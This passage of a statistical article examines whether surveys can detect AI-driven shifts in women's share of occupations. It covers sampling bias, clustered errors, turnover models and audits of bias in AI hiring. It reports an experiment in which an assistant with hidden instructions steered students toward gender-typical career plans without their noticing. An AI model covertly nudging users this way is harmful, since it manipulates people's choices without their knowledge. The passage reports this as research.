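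Now suppose that both occupations are exactly half female, so the true index is zero, and a survey reaches ten workers in each. If it finds six women in one occupation and four in the other, the index is 0.2, whichever occupation has the six. Because the formula uses absolute values, opposite errors both raise the index instead of canceling out. *On the Upward Bias of the Dissimilarity Index and Its Corrections* (Mazza and Punzo, 2015) proves that the bias is never negative. *On Measuring Segregation in Samples with Small Units* (Carrington and Troske, 1997) proposes modified indexes that measure how far a distribution departs from what random allocation would produce, instead of from perfect evenness.

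Allen, Burgess and Windmeijer (2009), in *More Reliable Inference for Segregation Indices*, simulated the bias for 50 units, which could be schools, firms or occupations. The table gives their results for a group that makes up 10% of the total.

| People observed per unit | Bias if true index is 0 | Bias if true index is 0.127 | Bias if true index is 0.225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +0.29 | +0.19 | +0.13 |
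| 30 | +0.24 | +0.14 | +0.09 |
| 50 | +0.19 | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| 200 | +0.09 | +0.03 | +0.02 |

The bias grows as the sample shrinks, so a shrinking survey can show segregation rising when it isn't. The CPS's sampling rate has fallen by 40% over the past twenty years. If the true index stayed at 0.225, a cut of that size, from 50 people per unit to 30, would by itself raise the measured index by 0.034. That is twice the 0.017 rise in the Black–white index from 2010 to 2019, as calculated from the much larger census and ACS samples.

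Smaller samples also inflated estimates of how much rich and poor families live apart. After 2000, researchers had to switch from the census long form, which sampled about 17% of households, to five-year ACS files, which sampled about 8%. In *Has Income Segregation Really Increased?*, Reardon, Bischoff and colleagues (2018) corrected for the resulting bias and found that income segregation among families had increased only half as much as earlier work had reported. They used two other segregation indexes, for which the bias has a simple formula. For the variance ratio index, the bias is roughly $(1-r)(1-R)/n$, where $r$ is the sampling rate, $R$ is the true index and $n$ is the average sample per unit.

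Allen and colleagues estimate the dissimilarity index's bias by simulation. They draw new samples from the observed distribution, calculate the average index $\bar D_b$ in those samples, and treat its difference from the observed index, $\bar D_b - D$, as the bias. Subtracting this bias from $D$ gives the corrected index, $2D - \bar D_b$. In the example where the number of people per unit is cut from 50 to 30, the correction reduces the false rise from 0.034 to 0.010. The correction fails when the group is small, the units are small and true segregation is low. With a 5% minority, ten people per unit and a true index of 0.056, the uncorrected index averages about 0.61 and the corrected one about 0.49.

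The bias is smaller for gender than for race, because women are a larger group and gender segregation is higher. When an occupation's share is far from the average, sampling errors in the two directions cancel out. But the effect an analyst is looking for is also small. A loop with a slope of +0.01 would raise the gender index by 1%, from 0.483 to 0.488, so even a slight change in the bias could hide it or be mistaken for it. *Sampling Distributions of Segregation Indexes* (Ransom, 2000) provides a test of whether a change in the index is larger than chance would produce.

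### Why hundreds of occupations are not hundreds of independent tests

The calculations for 500 occupations assumed that each one provides independent evidence. But layoffs at technology companies affect developers, programmers and systems analysts together, and those occupations also have similar AI exposure. If women's share falls in all three, the declines may come from the same event.

Adão, Kolesár and Morales (2018), in *Shift-Share Designs*, measured how badly shared errors can mislead a standard test. They generated random shocks to 396 manufacturing industries and calculated how exposed each of 722 U.S. local labor markets was to them, based on the industries located there. They tested whether this exposure explained real changes in employment and wages. Since the shocks were random, a test at the 5% level should have found an effect in 5% of the trials. For manufacturing employment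 it found one in 56%, because places with similar industries share many other influences. Grouping places by state, a common precaution, lowered the figure only to 45%, since places with similar industries are often in different states. Occupations with similar tasks can share errors in the same way.

Analysts usually deal with shared errors by calculating standard errors that allow any pattern of correlation within a *cluster*, such as a family of related occupations. The precision of the test then depends on how many clusters contribute substantially to the result. Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, summarize this as the effective number of clusters,

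$$G^* = \frac{1}{\sum_g s_g^2}$$

where $s_g$ is cluster $g$'s share of the total squared influence on the estimate. Ten clusters with equal influence give a value of 10. If one cluster has 61% of the influence, the value cannot exceed 2.7, however many others there are. The minimum detectable effect, which they call the detection floor, is approximately

$$\left(t_{0.975,\,G^*-1} + t_{0.80,\,G^*-1}\right) \times SE$$

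The two $t$ values replace the 1.96 and 0.84 in the usual formula and grow quickly when there are few clusters. Their sum is 2.9 with 24 equally influential clusters, 3.6 with 5.5 effective clusters, and 8.9 with 2.3 effective clusters.

Bertamini and colleagues compared employment growth in 24 European countries with an index of how fast the hiring of people with AI skills was growing relative to all hiring. Each increase of one standard deviation in the index was associated with 0.47 points less employment growth a year. Estonia had 61% of the influence by one measure, and the effective number of clusters was between 2.3 and 5.5, depending on the method. The detection floor was therefore between 0.86 and 2.13 points, and would have been 0.70 points even if all 24 countries had counted equally.

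Even the most favorable floor exceeds every employment effect that researchers have documented for earlier waves of automation. This is more informative than the floor being higher than the estimate, which Bertamini and colleagues acknowledge adds little because it is true of any estimate that is not statistically significant. When they divided employment into nine broad occupation groups, they had 1,458 observations but only about 4.7 effective clusters, because the clusters were still countries.

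A test across US occupations would have different clusters, but probably also few effective ones. Yu's 754 occupations belong to only 22 major groups, and AI use is very uneven across them. Yin and Ogut report that computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of US jobs but account for 32% of conversations on the consumer version of Claude and 52% of its business use. If each major group's influence matched its share of conversations, there would be about 6.4 effective clusters with the consumer data and 3.2 with the business data. These are rough estimates because the actual number depends on the regression.

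Shared errors also increase the standard error. With about 23 occupations in each major group and a correlation of 0.1 between their errors, the standard error could be up to 1.8 times as large. The full increase applies when every occupation in a group has the same value of $d_i X_i$. Computing comes fairly close, since most of its occupations are male-dominated and highly exposed. Allowing for larger standard errors and few clusters, the minimum detectable interaction in the ACS example would rise from about 0.01 to between 0.02 and 0.03, which corresponds to 0.6 to 0.9 points in an occupation that is 20% female. The pooled test would still be more sensitive than a test of developers alone, which can detect only 1.4 points or more, but it would probably miss a loop of 0.3 points.

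The result can also depend on a few occupations. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) analyzes 949 occupations, then repeats the analysis without the 5, 10, 20 and 50 that have the most job postings. The estimate for average AI exposure remained significant every time. For the dispersion of exposure, the *p*-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect, ranged from 0.06 to 0.23 depending on which occupations remained.

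### Testing many occupations and groups

If none of 500 occupations has changed in makeup, testing each one separately at the 5% level will still produce about 25 statistically significant results. Someone who reports only the most striking of these can give a plausible explanation for each, even though they all arose by chance.

The simplest safeguard, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 500 tests, a change has to exceed 3.9 standard errors instead of 1.96, and the minimum detectable change rises by about 70%. For women's share of developers in the ACS, it would rise from 1.4 points to 2.3. Adding more groups then raises the minimum relatively little. With four groups in each occupation, or 2,000 tests, it would be 2.5 points for developers. A less strict alternative controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected fraction of reported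 changes that are false. This suits a search for occupations that deserve a closer look, where a few false leads do little harm.

A pooled regression replaces the 500 tests with one only if the analyst runs it once. Yin and Ogut estimated effects for 15 groups of workers using each of five exposure scores, which makes 75 estimates. About four would be significant by chance alone. A researcher free to choose the group and score after seeing the results could report either a gain or a loss for women.

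Agreement among many versions of an analysis can also be misleading. Bertamini and colleagues ran 200 versions of their regression, and 198 gave a negative estimate. But 192 of them were variations on the same 144 observations, so they were far from 192 separate confirmations. The researchers deliberately avoid counting the significant results as evidence.

### Planting a known effect in old data

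The formulas for statistical power depend on guesses about shared errors and about how much occupations change without AI. An analyst can rely less on these guesses by adding an artificial effect to real survey records from before ChatGPT and checking how often the test detects it.

The analyst first chooses two years about five years apart that use the same list of occupations, such as 2012 and 2017 in the CPS, and then alters the later records to imitate a loop. In an occupation that is 20% female, recoding a random 1.5% of the women as men lowers women's share by 0.3 points. Other occupations get changes in proportion to their distance from balance and, for a test of the interaction, to their AI exposure. Next, the analyst draws many new samples from the altered records, keeping households and areas together, and runs the planned test on each. To allow for real movements in the workforce,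 the analyst should also repeat the procedure with other pairs of years and with exposure scores swapped between whole families of occupations. Shuffling the scores among individual occupations would break up the clusters and make the test look too precise.

The test's power is the fraction of runs in which it finds the planted loop. Running the same procedure with no planted effect gives the rate of false alarms, which should be 5%. Adão and colleagues ran this second kind of experiment and found that a standard test gave false alarms 56% of the time. To check their correction for sampling bias, Reardon and colleagues treated the ACS figures for each of 380 metropolitan areas as the true population and drew 100 samples at each of several sampling rates. They found that the corrected income segregation indexes were close to the true ones.

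A simulation can also show that a test is too cautious. Bertamini and colleagues created 2,000 artificial datasets in which AI hiring had no effect on employment. In 353 of them, a few countries dominated at least as much as in the real data. A test based on the effective number of clusters produced no false alarms in those 353, although about 18 would be expected at the 5% level. Bertamini and colleagues conclude that this test's *p*-value of 0.25 on the real data is uninformative, because the test could hardly have rejected anything.

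A simulation based on past CPS data probably overstates the power of a test that covers the 2020s. The CPS used a single occupation list from 2011 to 2019, which allows only four comparisons between years that are five years apart. All four overlap in time, so they are far from independent, and none includes a pandemic.

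## How slowly new entrants change an occupation

If newcomers take 5% of an occupation's jobs each year, nearly four in five of today's workers will still be there in five years. Even a large change in a gender or racial group's share of newcomers therefore changes its share of the workforce slowly, and pooling data from hundreds of occupations doesn't make that change any larger.

### The turnover model

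Suppose that newcomers replace a fraction $e$ of the workforce each year, and that AI suddenly lowers women's share of the newcomers by $d$ percentage points. If $s$ is the fall in women's workforce share so far, newcomers close a fraction $e$ of the remaining distance between $s$ and $d$ each year:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = e\,(d - s), \qquad\text{so}\qquad s(t) = d\,\bigl(1 - \exp(-et)\bigr)$$

If 5% of workers are replaced each year and a group's share of new entrants falls by four points, its share of the workforce falls by 0.9 points after five years and by 1.6 after ten. The workforce share takes almost 42 years to fall by 3.5 points, the smallest change that the CPS can reliably detect among developers.

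Fitting a trend helps only a little. The workforce share at first falls by $e \times d$, or 0.2 points a year, and then falls more slowly. Even if the slope changed by that much and stayed there, detecting the change among developers would take about 15 years of CPS data or eight years of ACS data, plus an equally long baseline. To produce a change of half a point a year, women's share of newcomers would have to drop by ten points, which among developers would cut it roughly in half.

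The model also works for an occupation whose makeup was already changing, if $s$ is defined as the share's distance from the path it would have followed without AI.

A sudden, permanent drop in the intake share is the easiest case to detect. If the same four-point drop built up evenly over five years as AI use spread, the workforce share would be only 0.5 points lower after five years and 1.2 points lower after ten.

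### Who leaves

The formula assumes that every worker is equally likely to leave, regardless of sex or time in the occupation. If everyone instead stayed for exactly 20 years, the replacement rate would still be 5%, but only the longest-serving workers would leave each year. The workforce share would then fall by 1.0 point after five years, 2.0 after ten, and the full four points after 20.

Many of the people who leave an occupation joined it recently. The Bureau of Labor Statistics models both occupational switching and labor force exits, and finds that switching peaks at ages 18 to 19 and declines steadily after that. New entrants therefore partly replace other recent entrants, which slows the change in the occupation's makeup. If a fifth of the jobs turned over at 17% a year and the rest at 2%, the overall rate would again be 5%, but the workforce share would fall by only 1.2 points after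 ten years and 2.6 after forty.

Women and men also leave at different rates. The same models give yearly probabilities of leaving for an example worker, a full-time healthcare practitioner with a bachelor's degree, when only age and sex vary. The probability is 6.0% for women and 4.8% for men at ages 25 to 29, and 4.7% and 3.5% at ages 30 to 34. Nearly all of the difference comes from women leaving the labor force, in some cases probably only temporarily. If developers followed the same pattern and nobody returned, a group of 25-year-old entrants that was 20.3% female would be 18.3% female ten years later, even without any change in hiring or any influence from AI.

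Departures can also change an occupation's makeup much faster than new entrants can. If layoffs removed 10% of women developers and 5% of men in one year, women's share would fall from 20.3% to 19.4%. A four-point fall in women's share of new entrants would take about five years to have the same effect. A sudden drop in a group's share of the workforce is therefore more likely to come from layoffs or a change in survey coding than from biased career advice.

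### Replacement rates for developers and physicians

Official projections give a rough value for $e$. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* and *Physicians and Surgeons* list the number of jobs in 2025, the number projected for 2035 and the average number of openings a year. Subtracting average yearly job growth from those openings leaves the number of workers who need replacing each year. The turnover model uses all the openings, because people who fill new jobs change a group's share of the workforce just as replacements do.

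| | Developers and testers | Physicians and surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs, 2025 | 1,905,400 | 862,800 |
| Projected jobs, 2035 | 2,090,800 | 894,100 |
| Openings a year | 106,100 | 22,100 |
| Leavers a year, share of workforce | 4.4% | 2.2% |
| Newcomers a year, share of workforce | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| Fall in workforce share after 5 years | 0.9 points | 0.5 points |
| Fall in workforce share after 10 years | 1.6 points | 0.9 points |
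| Years until it has fallen by 3.5 points | 39 | 83 |

*The last three rows assume a four-point fall in the intake share.*

Physicians' long, specialized training probably explains most of the difference, since few other jobs use that training. Both occupations change more slowly than average. For 2016 to 2026, the Bureau projected that each year 4.7% of all workers would leave the labor force and 6.4% would switch occupations. At that combined rate of 11.1%, a four-point fall in a group's share of new entrants would lower its share of the workforce by 1.7 points in five years.

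Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found a similar contrast in the profiles of people who changed jobs between 2022 and 2024. Overall, 64% of them moved to a different occupation. In hospitality and tourism, 91% did, while software developers mostly stayed in software development.

The official rates are less certain than they look in the table. They come from statistical models because, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational separations* (2018), neither of the underlying data sources is large enough for reliable estimates in every detailed occupation. When a CPS occupation combines several more detailed ones, the Bureau assigns the same rate to all of them. The model for switching describes moves to a different occupational group, so it may miss a developer who becomes a systems analyst, and the true replacement rate for developers could be higher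 than 5%.

Shrinking occupations take in fewer workers than they lose. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that programming jobs will decline by 7.3% between 2025 and 2035, but the number of full-time programmers fell much faster between 2000 and 2025, by an average of 2.7% a year. If 5% of programmers leave each year and employment keeps shrinking at that pace, each year's newcomers amount to 2.3% of the workforce. A four-point fall in a group's share of newcomers would then lower its share of the workforce by 0.8 points in ten years, half as much as if everyone who left were replaced.

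### From a school choice to a first job

The turnover model counts time from when newcomers begin work, but a chatbot may give them career advice long before that. If they begin work $L$ years after the advice, the workforce share does not fall until year $L$. By any later year $t$, it has fallen by $d\,(1-\exp(-e(t-L)))$.

Developers typically need a bachelor's degree, so a student's choice of major at 18 affects the workforce about four years later. If AI advice lowered women's share of future developers by four points at the time they chose a major, women's share of the workforce would be about 1.0 point lower ten years after the advice, compared with 1.6 points if there were no delay. A 14-year-old who gave up computing in 2023 would otherwise have graduated around 2031. With that eight-year delay, the ten-year fall is 0.4 points, well below what even the ACS can detect.

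The wait is longer in medicine because physicians need a bachelor's degree, four years of medical school, and three to nine years of internship and residency. An 18-year-old who decided against medicine in 2023 would otherwise have started a residency in about 2031 and finished between 2034 and 2040. Residents already work as doctors, so surveys probably start counting them as physicians after about eight years. By 2033, a four-point shift in the choices made in 2023 would change women's share of physicians by only 0.2 points.

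Other routes into an occupation are faster. Screening software affects who starts work that year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also notes that some people who fill openings don't need new training, such as economists, who can generally become budget analysts without further education. The first years of data could therefore show the effect of screening before any effect on schoolchildren is visible.

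### Adding the feedback loop

In a feedback loop, the change in the workforce also affects later newcomers. Let $r$ be the fraction of the accumulated fall that passes on to the intake. With $r = 0.5$, a workforce share that has fallen by one point lowers the intake share by another half a point, on top of the original $d$. The equation and its solution become

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = e\,(d + rs - s), \qquad s(t) = \frac{d}{1-r}\,\bigl(1 - \exp(-e(1-r)t)\bigr)$$

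In the long run, the workforce share falls by $d/(1-r)$ instead of $d$, so a loop with $r = 0.5$ doubles the final change. The table shows how long the difference takes to appear, again with 5% replacement and a four-point initial fall in the intake share.

| Fall in workforce share after | No loop ($r=0$) | $r=0.5$ | $r=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 10 years | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
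| 20 years | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 40 years | 3.5 | 5.1 | 8.0 |
| Long run | 4.0 | 8.0 | No limit in the model |

*All figures are in percentage points.*

The early figures barely differ because a loop acts on change that has already accumulated, and little accumulates in the first ten years. Even a runaway loop with $r = 1.5$, in which each fall causes a larger one, would lower the share by only 2.3 points in ten years. The formula also assumes that the loop works instantly. In practice, the extra effect would come even later, because the new makeup must first appear in training data and then in models that people use.

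If AI instead lowered the intake share by a slightly larger, constant 4.5 points, with no loop, the workforce share would also be 1.8 points lower after ten years. The two paths would differ by only 0.3 points after 20 years and 1.2 after 40. Even the 40-year difference is less than the ACS can reliably detect between two single years. Workforce data from the first decade therefore can't show whether a loop exists, even if they clearly show that women's share has fallen.

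Data collected much later could show an accelerating fall but would not prove that AI was the mechanism. People also take cues from who already works in an occupation, so role models and social pressure could produce a fall that fits the same equation without AI.

A more direct approach would measure the three links of an AI loop separately: from the workforce to the training data, from the data to the outputs, and from the outputs to people's or employers' decisions. If each link passes on a fixed proportion of the change, $r$ is the product of the three proportions. If each passed on half, $r$ would be 0.125, and the long-run fall would be 4.6 points instead of 4.0.

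### Research on demographic inertia

Researchers who study universities call this slowness *demographic inertia*. Bakian and Sullivan describe it in *Effectiveness of Institutional Intervention on Demographic Inertia* as the tendency of an established population structure that favors men to persist. Hargens and Long (2002) applied the idea to professors in *Demographic Inertia and Women's Representation among Faculty in Higher Education*. Later researchers cite them for the point that newly hired, more diverse groups need roughly a full career to replace older ones.

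The idea of demographic inertia can also apply across generations. *The Effect of Demographic Inertia on Increasing the Percent of Women* (2024) describes a 1967 study, co-written by Fuguitt, of how Black and white men's occupations related to their fathers'. The study applied the same mobility rates to both groups and found that Black men would take 60 years to approach white men's occupational status and 140 years to reach it.

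Shaw and Stanton (2012), in *Leaks in the pipeline*, built a model that separates inertia from continuing differences between women and men. It follows people from undergraduate study through graduate school and postdoctoral work to assistant and then tenured professorships. It gives women and men the same chance of moving from one stage to the next, so any remaining gap in the model comes from the time earlier intakes take to move through the stages. They compared the results with National Science Foundation data on US science and engineering from 1979 to 2006.

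Inertia explained nearly all of women's low share of tenured professorships. Women held 19% of these posts in 2006, and the model predicted 18% from the earlier makeup of assistant professors. Their low share was therefore poor evidence about tenure decisions at that time. The model failed at the previous step, where women were 28% of assistant professors but would have been 39% if women and men had progressed equally from graduate school. The model can't explain this gap, and Shaw and Stanton mention biased hiring and women's decisions not to apply as possible reasons.

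The largest of these studies, *Gendered hiring and attrition on the path to parity for academic faculty* (LaBerge and colleagues, 2024), used employment records for 268,769 tenured and tenure-track professors in 111 fields at doctorate-granting US universities, with gender inferred from names. Between 2011 and 2020, women's share of professors rose by an average of 4.8 percentage points per field. In 90% of the fields, hiring affected that share more than departures did.

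LaBerge and colleagues then projected the shares to 2060. If universities kept hiring women at the 2011–2020 rate, women's share of the faculty would rise by an average of 2.8 points over the 40 years, as newer professors replaced older ones. If women and men also left at the same rate at each career stage, the rise would be 4.5 points. If women's share of new hires instead grew by half a point every year, for a total of 20 points, their share of the faculty would rise by 16.7 points.

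These projections offer a check on the turnover model. In them, raising the intake share by half a point a year adds about 14 points to the 40-year rise. The simple formula gives 11 points with 5% replacement and 14 with 8%, so its assumption that everyone is equally likely to leave doesn't seem to cause a large error over such a long period. Professors are unusual, though, in having long careers and few routes in from other jobs.

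They estimate that higher departure rates among women left the universities with a net 1,378 fewer women over the decade. The effect was statistically significant in the combined data but not in 95 of the 111 fields, even with nearly complete records. Small fields hire few people in a year, so their figures vary by chance, and a survey could not remove that variation by reaching more of those people.

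### Indicators that respond sooner

The workforce share responds so late that it makes sense to look at earlier stages. The full four-point change could appear there within a year or two, although each stage has drawbacks.

Applications to colleges and employers change first, and they can also show where a change begins. Shaw and Stanton cite a study of faculty hiring in which women were slightly more likely than men to get an interview and a job, but made up a much smaller share of applicants than of new PhDs. Data on hires alone would not have separated who applied from who was chosen. However, application data usually come from one employer or one website, and a person can send any number of applications. If women sent a quarter of the applications for developer jobs and men then used AI tools to send twice as many as before, women's share would fall to 14% even though the applicants were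 the same people.

A change in what students choose to study appears in college majors within a year or two and in degrees after about four years. American colleges that take part in federal student aid report to the government every degree they award, so degree counts have no sampling error. Four years after the change, the graduating class could show the full four-point fall, while the workforce share would have barely begun to move.

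Surveys of students can show a change sooner, but they are rarely large enough to detect a small one. ZipRecruiter's *Record-High Women's Employment Meets the AI Stress Test* reports that 3.2% of women about to graduate in 2026 were in engineering programs, up from 2.8% the year before, and describes signs of a small shift toward male-dominated fields. The 2026 survey covered 1,500 students of both sexes. If half were women and the previous year's survey was the same size and had the same split, the number of women in engineering rose from about 21 to 24, an increase of less than half a standard error.

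The main problem with degree data is that degrees are an uncertain guide to later jobs. If half of new developers come from computing programs, a four-point fall in a group's share of computing graduates lowers its share of new developers by only two points, all else equal. Predictions from earlier stages can also be far off. In mathematics and computer science, Shaw and Stanton's model predicted that women would be 31% of graduate students and 37% of assistant professors in 2006, but the actual figures were 37% and 17%.

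The gaps between stages also change over time, so comparing two years doesn't cancel them out. Northwestern University's *Think again about gender gap in science* (2015) reports that men and women in science and engineering had become equally likely to go from a bachelor's degree to a PhD. An earlier forecast based on the old gap would have predicted too few women with PhDs. Miller, one of the researchers, also cites evidence that men and women with engineering PhDs are equally likely to become assistant professors, whereas Shaw and Stanton found far fewer women at that step than equal progression would produce. Degree data can reveal a change in education early on, but an analyst can't use it to predict a future workforce share to within a percentage point or two.

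First jobs measure the intake share directly, so they need no such conversion, but surveys capture few of them. At an entry rate of 5.3%, about 119,500 people become developers each year, and a month's CPS would include about 34 of them. A full year of surveys would provide the equivalent of about 108 separate people and could detect a change of about 15 points in women's share. The survey would also have to distinguish newcomers from developers who had only changed employers. Company hiring records are much larger but have the same problem, because most developers who change jobs remain developers. If a fifth of a company's hires are new to the occupation, a four-point fall in women's share of those newcomers lowers their share of all hires by only 0.8 points.

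### Young developers in the CPS and ACS

Age can stand in for time in the occupation, since nearly all developers in their early twenties are recent entrants. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation and age* gives the CPS numbers for 2024 but doesn't divide each age group by sex, so the table below assumes that 20.3% of each group are women. As before, it treats the CPS as a simple random sample and uses a design factor of 1.3 for the ACS.

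| Age | Developers, 2024 | Separate people, one year of CPS | Minimum detectable change, CPS | Minimum detectable change, ACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 129,000 | 117 | 14.7 points | 5.8 points |
| 25–34 | 742,000 | 672 | 6.1 points | 2.4 points |
| All ages | 2,077,000 | 1,880 | 3.7 points | 1.4 points |

Five years after a four-point fall in the intake share, almost every developer aged 20 to 24 would have entered the occupation since the fall, and the share in that age group would be nearly four points lower. That is more than four times the 0.9-point fall in the whole workforce, but the minimum change the CPS can detect is also four times as large for this age group. So the survey would have about a one in eight chance of detecting the fall among the youngest developers, compared with one in ten among all developers.

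Developers aged 25–34 are a somewhat better group to track. If ten years of new hiring had produced the full four-point fall in this group, the CPS would detect it 45% of the time, compared with 22% for developers of all ages. Age groups are useless for programmers, because a month's CPS includes only about six programmers aged 20 to 24.

In the ACS, women's share of developers aged 25 to 34 would have to fall by 2.4 points for the change to be detectable. That would take about six years if everyone entered the occupation at 25, and about nine if everyone entered at 22, because more of the group would have started before the change. A detectable fall in the whole workforce, 1.4 points, would also take about nine years, so tracking the younger group would reveal the change at most three years sooner.

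The most promising comparison uses developers aged 20 to 24 in the ACS and averages three years of data on each side of the change. This lowers the minimum detectable change to 3.3 percentage points. The ACS could then detect a four-point fall in women's share of new entrants about five years after it began, roughly four years sooner than with data on the whole workforce. The estimate would apply only to young entrants, who are a minority of newcomers, since the 129,000 developers in this age group accumulated over several years and the occupation takes in over 100,000 people a year.

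The makeup of the age group can also change for reasons that have little to do with bias. When hiring of young workers falls, as it has in some AI-exposed occupations since 2022, employers may recruit from different colleges or choose people with more experience, which can raise or lower women's share of the remaining entrants. Less hiring also shrinks the survey sample. With 20% fewer developers aged 20 to 24, the minimum detectable change for the three-year ACS comparison would rise from 3.3 points to as much as 3.7.

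## How large an effect experiments with AI systems suggest

A four-percentage-point fall in women's share of new developers would take years to detect in a survey of the whole occupation, and nobody has shown that AI causes a change of that size. Whether a survey is large enough depends on the size of the effect one expects, and experiments with AI systems are the best available guide to that size. Some test whether AI changes people's beliefs about an occupation, which could affect who tries to enter it. Others test whether AI changes which applicants employers choose.

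### Images, writing help and career advice

The idea that pictures could influence who enters an occupation predates image generators. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, altered the mix of men and women in search results and found that people's estimates of the real mix moved in the same direction. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, found that such results also influenced judgments about whom to hire for unfamiliar jobs. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault and colleagues (2024) had people look up occupations online and found that those who searched for images showed stronger gender associations than those who searched for text. All three studies measured beliefs or hypothetical decisions, and none observed anyone choosing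 a career.

Generated images have a similar slant. Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025), in *The Digital Mirror*, examined more than 750 DALL·E 3 and Ideogram images of occupations and found that both tools reinforced gender stereotypes, though to different degrees. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), a collection of AI-generated scenes, reports that Midjourney depicted a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations when the prompt named the occupation but no gender. Official figures give women's share of workers in eight of those 11 occupations, and in seven of the eight it is above 47.1%, their share of all US employment.

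How biased AI-generated pictures of an occupation seem depends partly on the group they are compared with. *Newer Is Not Fairer*, which generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four models, compares its "scientists" with a broad group that is 48% female. Women are about 20% of physicists but 75% of psychologists, so the same images could exaggerate the gender imbalance in one field and understate it in another.

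*Contaminated Collaboration* measures AI's influence on people. Each of 123 students wrote a career plan for a fictional graduate, either without AI, with a neutral assistant, or with an assistant that had hidden instructions to favor gender-typical careers. A plan counted as stereotyped if more than 60% of US workers in the suggested job had the same gender as the graduate. Of the plans written with the biased assistant, 71% were stereotyped, compared with 45% of those written without AI and 39% of those written with the neutral assistant. None of the students reported noticing anything unusual about the suggestions.

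Each condition had only about 40 students, so the 26-point difference between the biased assistant and no AI has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 47 points. The effect of the neutral assistant, which is closer to what most people use, could be anything from a 27-point fall to a 15-point rise. The experiment lasted one session, and the students were planning someone else's career. *Contaminated Collaboration* also cites a German-language study in which AI help with peer review transferred no measurable bias, probably because the assistant's suggestions were not biased.

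A model might give women and men different advice even without special instructions. *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* tested this by asking a model to suggest jobs and industries for Italian graduates. The suggested jobs (*p* = 0.27) and industries (*p* = 0.38) did not differ significantly by gender, but the adjectives describing the graduates did (*p* = 0.002).

In a rough calculation that assumes 20% of new developers would be women without AI, career advice would have to deter about 6% of those women to lower their share by one point, and about 24% to lower it by four points. In the writing experiment, 70% of plans for female graduates suggested a female-typical job when the assistant was biased, compared with 15% when it was neutral. If advice to every woman differed by the same 55 percentage points, and one in ten of those affected acted on it, about 5.5%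 would be deterred and women's share of new developers would fall by 0.9 points. The one in ten is a guess, and few real assistants have instructions to stereotype people.

### Audits of models that choose among applicants

Researchers usually audit a hiring model by giving it the same application twice, with only the name or pronouns changed. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, asking seven language models released in 2025 whether to interview each applicant. They used 1,336 pairings of a résumé with a software engineering job. They also tested loan and university admissions decisions, and looked only for biases that the models rarely mentioned in their written reasoning.

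The experiments showed 52 such biases across the three tasks, averaging 3.4 percentage points. In hiring, five of the seven models showed a gender bias. The 11 gender effects reported for hiring range from 2.8 to 5.1 points, average 3.4, and all favor women. Some of them come from different ways of signaling gender to the same model, so the 11 are not independent.

Arcuschin and colleagues regard their estimates as lower bounds, because their strict statistical tests screen out borderline results. But strict tests also exaggerate the effects that pass. With the usual sample of 1,000 to 2,000 pairs, the smallest bias the method could reliably detect was 4 to 5 points, so a true bias of 3 points would pass mainly when chance made it look larger. Arcuschin and colleagues cite earlier work by Karvonen and Marks that found larger effects, of 6 to 12 points, on the same résumés. They attribute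 the difference partly to the written reasoning in their own tests.

A second audit also found a small disadvantage for men, specifically white men. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) collected 7,909 decisions from four models on invented profiles in hiring, lending and medical triage. Each profile came in six versions, with names that suggested a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. In the hiring results that passed their statistical checks, names suggesting a white man received the lowest scores. The effect was less than a third as large as the typical variation when a model scores the same profile again.

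Morla and colleagues reported a substantial disparity in their first draft because the gap between the highest and lowest of the six groups was 2.4 times the gap between two repeated runs. They then realized that the range of six random numbers is on average 2.25 times the difference between two, so almost all of the apparent disparity came from comparing six groups with two runs.

*Who Gets the Callback?* suggests the opposite for postings that mention coding or hardware skills. An analyst therefore can't assume that AI screening would lower women's share of developers, and should test for a change in either direction.

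### What happens with real recruiters and applicants

The effect of a biased model on hiring also depends on how recruiters choose without it. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared the two at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, using 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. For each vacancy, a model produced a list of 100 candidates, which the recruiter could use or skip before searching the database. Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which women were selected by the rate for men, so that 1 means equal rates:

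| Selection method | Ratio of women's rate to men's | Women's share selected from a pool that is 20% female |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter alone | 0.81 | 16.9% |
| Model alone | 0.70 | 14.9% |
| Recruiter who first looked at the model's list | 0.85 | 17.6% |

*The last column applies the unrounded ratios to a hypothetical pool.*

In this example, replacing recruiters with the model would lower women's share by two percentage points, but giving recruiters the model's list would raise it by 0.7 points. The second comparison is less certain than it looks, because recruiters decided when to use the list and may have used it for different kinds of jobs. The ratios also compare all women in the database with all men, whatever their qualifications, so they partly reflect which vacancies Jobindex handled. They measure whom recruiters contacted, since the portal doesn't record who was hired.

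Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, ran a field experiment with 3,296 applicants for real US jobs as programmers, web designers or content creators. Some were invited to record answers to interview questions without an interviewer present, and 40% did. In a control group with no interview, 85% confirmed that they were still interested. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recorded interview, but there was no such gap in the control group. The gap was similar whether applicants expected a person or an AI to judge them, so the recording seems to have deterred women more than the AI did.

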